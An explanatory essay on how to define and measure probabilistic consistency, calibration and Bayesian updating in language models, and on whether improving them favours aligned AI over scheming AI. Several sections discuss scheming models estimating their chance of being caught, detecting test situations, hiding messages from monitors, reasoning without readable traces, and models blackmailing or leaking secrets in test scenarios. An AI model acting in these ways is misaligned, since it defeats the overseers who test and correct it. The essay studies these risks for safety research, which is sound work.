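# Which reasoning qualities favour aligned AI: defining and measuring probabilistic consistency and calibrated belief updating

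## Credences, consistency, calibration and updating

Reasoning qualities are features of how a person or machine forms and revises beliefs, such as whether its probabilities are consistent with each other or whether it changes its mind by a sensible amount when it gets new evidence. They are distinct from knowledge. Philosophers and statisticians had ways to define and measure several of them long before language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) existed. These qualities matter to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing great harm, partly because language models may end up doing much of the field's research.

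WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* describes reasoning as dual-use because it lets safety researchers work faster but would also let an AI with bad goals take control. The post, which dates from May 2026 or later, proposes that researchers name the qualities they think help safety more than danger, then measure them against unwanted behaviours such as strategic deception. Researchers could then test whether a model that becomes more consistent in its probabilities also becomes more inclined to deceive, or better at it. The post rests on a strong intuition that some way of improving reasoning favours safety, and it reports no measurements. It also criticises people already working on better AI reasoning for not explaining why their work would help safety more than danger, which seems fair.

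An aligned system pursues the goals its developers intended. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts systems that behave as intended with systems that form ambitious aims of their own and deceive or manipulate people to achieve them. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it may do so openly. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned, and anyone who reads the code can see it. Scheming is a form of misalignment in which the model pursues unintended goals while appearing aligned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives an old reason to worry about scheming, which is that most goals would put an artificial agent at odds with human interests and so give it an incentive to deceive its operators.

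A scheming model has to estimate how likely its overseers are to catch it and whether its situation is real or a test. An aligned model makes the same kind of estimate when it judges how likely a safety technique is to fail. The same rules of probability apply to both models because those rules don't refer to anyone's goals.

### Credences and the probability axioms

A credence is the probability a reasoner assigns to a claim. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Philosophers disagree about what a credence fundamentally is. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* treats it as a measure of willingness to act on the claim. Others treat it as an estimate of the claim's truth value, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Language models add a practical difficulty, since researchers must first choose how to obtain the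 number from the model (elicitation).

Credences that fit together obey the axioms of probability. There are three in the standard statement, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out:

- No credence is below 0.
- The claim that covers every possibility has credence 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

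P(A) denotes the credence in a claim A. Researchers who check real forecasters rely mostly on two consequences of the rules of probability. First, exactly one of A and not-A is true, so P(A) and P(not A) must sum to 1. Second, A can come true with or without B, so P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). Neither term can be negative, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). For example, a forecaster is inconsistent if they think a company is more likely to release a product this year and profit from it than to release it this year.

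Probabilistic consistency is agreement of a set of credences with these axioms. Many writers, philosophers especially, call it coherence.

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms uses bets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which adds up to 1.05. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105, gets back $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch Book. One objection is that a person can be very confident of something and still refuse to bet because she hates the anxiety. Another is that losing money is a practical reason to make one's credences consistent, but does little to show that they were bad as beliefs.

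Consistency is a weaker constraint than it may seem. A person can have credence 0.99 that the Moon is hollow and 0.01 that it isn't without violating any axiom. The axioms alone place almost no limits on a person's prior, which is the set of credences she holds before seeing the evidence. "Subjective" Bayesians permit any consistent prior. "Objective" Bayesians also require, roughly, that credence be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one.

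In another respect, consistency is far too demanding. Logical truths hold in every possibility, so the axioms require credence 1 in all of them, including theorems nobody has proved yet. No human meets that standard. The usual reply is that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it. On that view, the useful measure of a reasoner is its degree of inconsistency.

### Bayes' theorem

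The axioms constrain credences at one moment. Bayesian updating concerns how they change. When evidence E arrives, the reasoner drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up the rest, by a common factor, until they sum to 1 again. Philosophers call this conditionalization. Bayes' theorem gives the result for any claim H:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.70 that a new training method makes models lie less. She runs an experiment that has a 0.8 chance of a positive result if the method works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. If she had the same credence in each of 100 such methods, she would expect 70 to work. She would expect positive results from 56 of those 70, and from 9 of the 30 that don't work. Since 56 of the 65 positive results would come from methods that work, her credence after a positive result should be 56/65, or about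 0.86. The other 35 results would be negative, 14 of them from methods that work, so her credence after a negative result should be 14/35, or 0.40.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. She starts at 7 to 3 in favour. A positive result is 0.8/0.3 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't, and multiplying 7 to 3 by that ratio gives 56 to 9, which is again a probability of 0.86. The ratio measures the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on her initial confidence. A researcher who went from 0.70 to 0.72 would have moved in the right direction but by much too little, and one who went to 0.98 would have moved too far. So a test of updating has to measure the size of the change as well as its direction.

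Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* gives a mixing rule that can be used to check these credences. Under this rule, a present credence equals the average of the possible later ones, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. Here the average is 0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.70, which matches her present credence. Bad news would lower her credence by 0.30 and good news would raise it by only 0.16, but the two balance because good news is nearly twice as likely. If she expected the experiment to raise her credence on average, she ought to raise it now.

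Conditionalization has trouble with reasoners who learn by thinking. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had no new observations. On the usual reading of conditionalization, a person with no new evidence should not change her credences at all. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. They have proposed repairs, but the unmodified rule fits best when new information comes from outside the reasoner.

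### Calibration and the Brier score

A reasoner can have consistent credences and follow the rules for updating them, yet still be badly wrong about the world. Calibration measures how well credences match what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a credence of 70% turn out true, and likewise at every other level. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), reported that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. He also pointed out that being calibrated can mean little. If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

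Dawid's main result concerns a forecaster who makes one forecast a day and learns each outcome before making the next. Dawid proved that if this forecaster's credences are consistent, he must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. The proof concerns only what the forecaster expects and assumes nothing about the actual weather, so a consistent forecaster whose picture of the weather is wrong will expect to be calibrated and will not be. He must also keep expecting it however bad his record looks. Dawid thought this was a real problem for the theory, since no sensible person trusts his own calibration that much. However, if the forecaster's prior leaves room for the true process and the data are enough to identify it, his forecasts do become calibrated under fairly mild conditions.

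Researchers mostly use the Brier score when they want a single number that covers more than calibration. It is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast, a credence of 0.7 scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the claim is true and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is false.

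The score comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring schemes tempt forecasters to play the system and announce something other than what they believe. His score removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is p and she announces q. The score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

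and she can do nothing about the last term. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when q equals p, so honesty is her best policy. Leaving out the squaring spoils this. With a penalty equal to the plain gap, a forecaster whose credence is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she is honest and 0.30 if she claims to be certain, so she does better by exaggerating.

Brier's example covers ten days, three of them rainy. He added the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored better because the forecaster could, to some extent, tell wet days from dry ones.

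Consistency, calibration and accuracy are different properties, as a similar example with ten days shows. It rains on three of the ten days, which represent a long run with the same proportions. The Brier scores use the modern scale and are averaged over the claims "rain" and "no rain".

| Credences in rain / no rain | Consistent? | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.70 every day | yes | yes | 0.21 |
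| 0.90 / 0.20 on wet days, 0.20 / 0.90 on dry days | no (sum is 1.10) | no (her 90% claims always come true) | 0.025 |

Most people would prefer the second forecaster. A third who gave 0.80 for rain and 0.20 for no rain every day would be perfectly consistent but badly calibrated, and far less accurate than either of the other two, with a score of 0.46.

Still, inconsistency reduces accuracy somewhat, and this gives the axioms a better defence than the one about bets. For the person above, with 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, the two squared gaps add up to 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. Had she taken 0.025 off each credence, so that they summed to 1, the totals would have been slightly better either way, at 0.15125 and 1.05125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Joyce in 1998 with the general argument that, for any inconsistent set of credences, some other set is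 more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. But the gain here is only about a thousandth, and making credences consistent does very little for a forecaster who doesn't know much about A.

### What "differential" means

The hope that certain reasoning qualities favour aligned AI draws on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that bans on dangerous technologies are hard to enforce if the technology has large commercial value, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and antibacterial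 drugs before biological weapons.

Bostrom called advances that help offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security point of view, except when made by responsible countries, which could gain a lead from them. Similarly, a reasoning quality is differentially beneficial if it increases the good done by aligned systems more than the harm done by misaligned or misused ones. A quality that helps safety research does not necessarily meet this condition.

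Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation and information technology among the things worth pursuing vigorously because they make people smarter, individually and collectively. This reason holds only if the added intelligence works for people, and we can't assume that with a misaligned AI.

Later writers applied the idea to kinds of AI ability. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) calls for AI systems that are strong at finding out what is true relative to their other abilities. One of its three comparisons is between how well an AI can persuade people of true things and how well it can persuade them of anything. Another is between understanding the world, as in forecasting or policy analysis, and building new technology. The author tentatively suspects that more understanding relative to building is good, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that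 better understanding might prevent. The two abilities also seem partly separable, because builders usually get quick feedback on whether a thing works, while people who study politics or strategy have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for their own biases.

The case for a benefit is that most of the danger comes from mistakes, since hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over. The Forethought author guesses that if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, the chance of a takeover would more than halve. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* goes further and describes a scenario in which AI advisers are competent enough to see that letting AI rapidly improve itself is too dangerous, and persuade people to pause. For either argument to hold, the AI must reason well and report what it thinks, and people must listen.

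The remaining comparison on Forethought's list is between the knowledge developers can use for their goals and the knowledge an AI can use for its own. Suppose a company trains a system to predict the stock market. The system may develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but the company sees only a list of prices. If the system were misaligned, it could surprise its developers by using abilities that they could not use and might not know about.

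## Criteria for calling a reasoning quality differentially beneficial

Nobody can directly measure whether a reasoning quality is differentially beneficial, because the answer depends on future systems and on what companies do with them. Researchers can, however, collect evidence on four narrower questions:

- Independence: does the quality differ between models that are equally capable overall?
- Neglect: would companies leave the quality out of their models unless someone pushed for it?
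- Co-movement: when training improves the quality, how much more deceptive does the model become?
- Substitution: does the quality let a developer get an ability it needs from a weaker and less dangerous model?

### Independence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. General capability is the common factor behind those scores. If a reasoning quality rises with general capability, every company that builds a stronger model also improves that quality. A researcher who works on it may just be doing ordinary capability research.

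Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to check for this. They used 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
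2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed overall size. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and compute the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares rankings. It is 100% if both scores put the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

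The first principal component explained 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models, so one number summarises these models fairly well. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81% with capability in chat models. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −67%. Ren and colleagues count negative correlations as low, since nobody can raise the score just by building a bigger model. But a correlation of −67% means that resistance to sycophancy tends to get worse as models become more capable, so the two are not independent.

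They also found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. People give similar arguments for two kinds of test of whether a model withstands attacks, but scores on the kind that uses deliberately tricky text had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while scores on a test using real users' attempts to talk models out of their refusals had a correlation of −31%. This is a reason to distrust intuitions about which reasoning qualities favour safety, including the one behind WX Blog's proposal.

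Their results for calibration depend on the measure. Root mean square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between a model's confidence and its share of correct answers, with answers grouped by confidence. In chat models tested on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, better calibration by this measure had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy. For the Brier score, the correlation was 95.5%.

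The reason is that the Brier score contains accuracy. Let a(c) be the share of correct answers among those a model gives with confidence c. Then

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The left-hand average is the squared calibration error. The right-hand average shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly with a constant confidence of 80%, while another answers 60% correctly with a constant confidence of 60%. The second model is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is worse (0.24 versus 0.10). The Brier score can therefore show whether training improved a single model's calibration if its accuracy stayed the same, but it is a bad way to rank different models on calibration.

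The 20% figure is less reliable than it looks. Ren and colleagues computed it against accuracy on the same questions rather than against their capability score. They write that the choice of dataset made no significant difference, but for chat models the correlation was 39% on medical questions and 48% on questions about everyday physical situations, which is above their own threshold. When they rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number chosen to improve calibration, the three correlations fell to between −8% and 31%. Calibration error still seems much less correlated with ability than the Brier score is, but the strength of the correlation depends on the questions.

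Later studies disagree about whether more capable models are better calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines calibration on the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. In the settings its theory covers, it reports no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models. It notes that earlier researchers found calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions.

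*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration error falls as models get larger because their accuracy rises towards their stated confidence. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and the larger models did not hedge more.

The result can reverse when accuracy is held equal. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on hard questions where all three gave the same answer. All three were therefore right 54% of the time, but their Brier scores worsened with model size. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows why measuring a correlation with capability is different from holding capability fixed.

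It still makes sense to control for general capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single component accounts for 79% of the variance in a recent set of frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one number predicts scores well, but it cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A reasoning quality could look independent of general capability only because it correlates with coding skill.

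A low correlation with capability can also come from a bad measurement. A benchmark that returned random numbers would pass the independence test. To rule this out, researchers need two separate measures of the same quality that still correlate after adjusting both for capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for willingness to help with harmful requests. One measure was how much of a harmful task a model carried out, and the other was how it responded to forbidden requests that used known tricks for getting past refusals. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, the measures had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. This willingness therefore seems to be a real trait that differs between models with similar knowledge. Probabilistic consistency ought to pass the same check before anyone calls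 it an independent quality.

The number of models matters too, because testing a reasoning quality on only a handful could easily show a strong relationship that doesn't exist. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a clear trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

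### Neglect

A quality that passes the independence test may still need no outside help, because companies may want it too. They have a commercial reason to train for calibration, for example, since customers would like an assistant that indicates when it is likely to be wrong. The neglect test measures how far commercial training would produce a quality anyway. It uses trends across successive models, what companies train for, and how strongly the quality correlates with the amount of computation used in training. Ren and colleagues calculated this correlation for many safety benchmarks and found that it was 83% for TruthfulQA. They conclude that if a safety property improves with scale, safety researchers should probably work on problems that scale won't solve.

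The evidence on calibration is mixed. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compares commercial and openly available models from 2025 and early 2026, and finds that many, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, state near-maximum confidence on almost every question. The exception among the commercial models was Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 83.8% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 83.8%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was only 0.027. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, was not as well calibrated. So by early 2026 most commercial training had not produced good calibration, but at least one company had achieved it. The paper also presents a training method that gives a small model calibration close to that of the best commercial ones. If that result holds up, companies could stop neglecting calibration fairly cheaply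 whenever they wanted to.

There is a stronger case that developers will neglect conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning by argument about questions whose answers cannot be checked by experiment or proof. Programming gives quick feedback, and many customers pay for help with it. Customers can't easily compare models on strategic or philosophical questions that take years to settle. Training data for such questions are scarce, and the harm from bad answers may appear only when it is too late to fix. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three benchmarks of this kind of reasoning. Researchers could use such an index to track whether conceptual reasoning falls behind coding from one generation of models to the next.

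Some qualities that companies neglect shouldn't be promoted. For example, there is little commercial demand for models that can hide secret messages in ordinary text, which is good for safety. A gap in today's models may also close next year without researchers' help, in which case their work only brings the improvement forward. Publishing a benchmark may itself end the neglect, because any company, including a reckless one, can then train models to do well on it.

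### Co-movement

The measurements that WX Blog proposes would show what happens when someone deliberately trains a quality, which comparing existing models doesn't show. The post's example is the extent to which an "increase in probabilistic consistency" would "also lead to increase in deception propensity or capability". The eventual aim is a benchmark on which any progress would favour safe systems over unsafe ones.

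The post doesn't describe an experiment, but a simple one might use two copies of the same model. A researcher would train one copy to make its credences consistent and give the other the same amount of training on ordinary problems. She would then measure consistency, general capability and deception in both. Without the second copy, she couldn't tell whether a rise in deception came from better consistency or just from extra training.

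She would need to measure propensity and ability separately. Propensity is how often a model deceives when it has the chance and nobody has told it to. Ability is how often it succeeds when it tries, which a researcher can measure by telling it to deceive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the training the model deceives at 2% of its opportunities and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, which makes two successful deceptions per 1,000 opportunities. After the training, it deceives at 1% of its opportunities and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, which makes three. Successful deception has risen by half, but a researcher who measured only propensity would report that the training had halved deception.

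Evidence from existing models suggests that propensity can vary independently of ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take risky actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and finds only a weak correlation with general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models and one of the most inclined to take such actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also strong, was much less inclined. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that knowledge useful for making weapons rose almost in step with general capability.

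Wang and colleagues also tested how often models blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. In a set of 40 models, it was −0.16. We can't tell from these data whether the relationship really weakened, so they are a poor basis for predicting whether better reasoning would make a model behave worse.

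A co-movement experiment can mislead in several ways. The most worrying is that a deceptive model may detect the experiment, and better-calibrated credences would help it do so. Training could therefore reduce the deception that researchers see without reducing deception outside the laboratory.

The way researchers score bad behaviour can also produce false results. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI actions as safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues point out that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the main measure. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. A reasoning quality that only made models more likely to answer "unsafe" could therefore look like an improvement.

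Measuring one bad behaviour is also not enough to show how a reasoning quality affects the others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and finds that explaining the scores well takes three separate factors. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness. A researcher who trained a model for consistency and found no change in refusals would therefore have learned very little about whether the training affected lying.

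WX Blog also sets no limit on how much extra deception the co-movement test should allow. Most useful reasoning abilities probably help a deceptive model at least slightly, so a limit of zero would exclude almost all of them. Whether a small rise in deception is acceptable depends partly on what a developer gains in return.

### Substitution

The substitution argument comes from debates about handover, the idea that AI companies may at some point let AI systems do safety research and strategy without humans checking most of the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, discusses how companies might do this in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* The AI systems would need to be good at conceptual reasoning. If companies get that ability only by building generally stronger models, those models would also be better at scheming. Training conceptual reasoning directly might let companies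 stop at a weaker model.

Suppose that under ordinary training a model's conceptual ability and scheming ability both equal its general ability, and that safety work requires a conceptual ability of 10. Researchers then find a way to raise conceptual ability by 2 at any level of general ability, which also raises scheming ability by 0.6.

| What the developer does | General level | Conceptual ability | Scheming ability |
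|---|---|---|---|
| Trains without the boost until conceptual ability is 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uses the boost and stops when conceptual ability is 10 | 8 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Uses the boost and trains until the same date as before | 10 | 12 | 10.6 |

The boost reduces scheming ability by 1.4 if the developer stops as soon as the model is good enough, and raises it by 0.6 if the developer keeps to its schedule. The technical discovery is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's conduct.

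A developer might also use part of the boost to train a weaker model and keep the rest as extra conceptual ability. If the boost is worth b, s is the fraction used to train a weaker model, and t is the fraction that carries over to scheming, then scheming ability changes by (t − s) × b. Here t is 0.3, so the boost lowers scheming ability if the developer gives up more than 30% of the possible gain in conceptual ability. If t were above 1, scheming ability would rise even if the developer used the whole boost to train a weaker model.

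There is some reason to think t is below 1, because a successful schemer needs skills besides good judgement, such as reasoning without leaving a readable trace or passing hidden messages to other copies of itself. Training in conceptual reasoning wouldn't obviously improve these skills. On the other hand, such training could help a model work out how its overseers test it. It could also lead a model to reflect on its goals and notice that they conflict with its developers' goals, which would raise its propensity to scheme as well as its ability.

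How dangerous a model is depends on oversight as well as on its scheming ability. Suppose overseers can reliably stop schemers with ability up to 9. The model without the boost is already beyond their control at 10, so a developer who reaches 10.6 may not make matters much worse, while one who stops at 8.6 gets a model they can control. Now suppose overseers can stop schemers with ability up to 10.3. The model without the boost was already under control, so stopping at 8.6 gains little, but reaching 10.6 could be disastrous. An aligned model with conceptual ability 12 would also do better safety work than one with 10, and a developer might reasonably accept some extra risk for that.

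To run this test on a real quality, researchers would need to know how much ordinary scaling the boost replaces, and how much scaling would produce the same rise in scheming ability. Co-movement experiments could provide part of this information. Researchers would also need to predict whether developers will stop early, which no laboratory experiment can establish. A company that fears its rivals may prefer to keep the larger model. If humans keep checking all the work, the number of available checkers may limit progress more than the model's conceptual ability does, in which case the boost mostly adds risk.

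The argument also assumes that the weaker model is aligned or that its developer can control it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, which defends speeding up abilities that improve safety more than they increase danger, acknowledges this dependence on alignment. It quotes Wei Dai, who has proposed improving AI systems' strategic competence, warning that doing so could make it easier for misaligned systems to take over.

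### When the tests disagree

In the invented example, ordinary training raises conceptual ability and general level together, and the two are perfectly correlated, so conceptual ability completely fails the independence test before the boost exists. It still does well on the substitution test if the developer stops early. Both results can hold because a correlation among existing models doesn't limit what new kinds of training can do. Similarly, tall people weigh more on average, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter. Failing the independence test is still a warning, since it means that no developer has yet separated conceptual ability from general level.

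Co-movement and substitution can also conflict. The boost raises scheming ability by 0.6 in a model of the same general level, so a researcher who looked only for increases in deception would reject it and miss that a developer who stopped early would have a model much less capable of scheming. A quality that leaves deception unchanged could still be useless for substitution if it doesn't help with the work the developer needs done.

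Calibration does reasonably well on independence when measured by calibration error, and many companies had neglected it by early 2026. Its value as a substitute for general capability is less clear. Good calibration doesn't enable a weak model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, although it could help people identify which of the model's answers they need to check. Its effect on deception needs to be tested experimentally.

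The independence and neglect tests mainly show whether work on a quality would make a difference, while the co-movement and substitution tests help show whether that difference would be good. A skill like hiding messages could do well on the first two and still be one that nobody should improve. So if the tests conflict, it seems right to give more weight to co-movement and substitution, even though substitution relies on a guess about how companies will behave.

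None of the four tests adequately covers the misuse of an obedient model. Someone planning to seize power illegally would also benefit from better forecasting and strategy. A weaker model might help that person less, but if they ran the company or the government, they could remove any safeguards in their way.

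## Consistency checks on AI forecasts

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2035 against the outcome until 2035, but they can find some errors sooner by checking whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use a similar example to argue that such checks will still work when AI systems outperform humans at a task and no human can mark their answers.

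Chess engines play better than any human, so nobody can reliably grade their judgement of a single position. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions along with rotated and mirrored copies. On its scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In similar tests, letting the engine search eight times as many moves made inconsistencies 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

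Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probability that each of 175 events would happen and the probability that it would not. The two answers should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 53% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4. GPT-4, the stronger model, had a smaller advantage on a harder check based on Bayes' theorem, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The two products differed by more than 0.04 in 69% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 59% for GPT-4.

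The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Large negation errors fell from 11% to 3% of cases. But large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17%, and the results for Bayes' theorem did not improve. A model can therefore get better at one rule without becoming more consistent in general.

A model can pass the checks and still be wrong, because false beliefs can be consistent with one another. Fluri and colleagues also suggest that consistency checks could expose lies, assuming it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. If so, training a deceptive model to be more consistent would make it harder to catch.

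### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated benchmark. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect base questions with yes-or-no answers. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write 1,000 more from news articles. All of these questions resolved in mid-2024, after the training data of the tested models ended.
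2. Have GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write logically related questions, such as the negation of a base question or the conjunction of two.
3. Discard bad sets. A model rates how relevant the base questions are to each other, so that nobody has to forecast SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another check removes sets in which, for example, the supposed negation isn't really the opposite of the original.
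4. Put each question to the forecaster separately, so that it can't see its other answers.
5. Score how badly the answers in each set contradict each other.

There are ten checks. In the table, A, B and C are claims about the future.

| Check | What consistent credences satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in any wording |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
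| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
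| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The expected evidence check applies the mixing rule for Bayesian updating to answers that a model gives all at once. In one question set, A is the global space industry earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and B is the Democrats winning the US House of Representatives in 2026. If a model gives B a 50% chance, and gives A a 30% chance if B happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, it should give A a 25% chance overall.

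A forecaster can pass some of these checks without reasoning well. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It passes seven of the ten checks in total, failing only "but" and the two conditional checks, because it gives the conjunction 0.5 rather than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### The arbitrage metric

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. A trader can make a Dutch Book against it by selling it a bet on A for 0.60 and a bet on not-A for 0.50, each of which pays 1.00 if it wins. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the model pays 1.10, gets back 1.00, and is sure to lose 0.10.

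This loss isn't a good measure of inconsistency. At fixed prices, the trader could keep repeating the bets and make unlimited money. The loss per pair of bets is also the same for all gaps of the same size. A model with credences of 0.89 in A and 0.01 in not-A would lose 0.10 too, this time by selling both bets for 0.90. But its 0.01 is a much worse mistake, because its credence in A implies that not-A has a probability of 0.11, which is eleven times as high.

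Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which prices move as the trader bets. The model's credence c is the opening price of a claim. A trader who moves the price from c to p gains

log(p / c) if the claim is true, and log((1 − p) / (1 − c)) if it is false,

using natural logarithms. The trader chooses a new price for every claim in the set. The arbitrage metric is the largest total gain that the trader can guarantee in advance:

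arbitrage metric = maximum over new prices of (minimum over possible outcomes of the trader's total gain)

Only logically possible outcomes count, so A and not-A can't both be true. If a question is conditional on something that doesn't happen, the gain on it is zero.

In the example, the trader moves A to p and not-A to 1 − p. The total gain is log(p/0.6) + log(p/0.5) if A is true, and log((1 − p)/0.4) + log((1 − p)/0.5) if A is false. Raising p increases the gain in one case and reduces it in the other, so the best guarantee is where they are equal. That happens at p = 0.5505, and the gain is about 0.010 either way. For any negation pair, the result is

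−2 log( √(P(A) × (1 − P(not A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not A)) )

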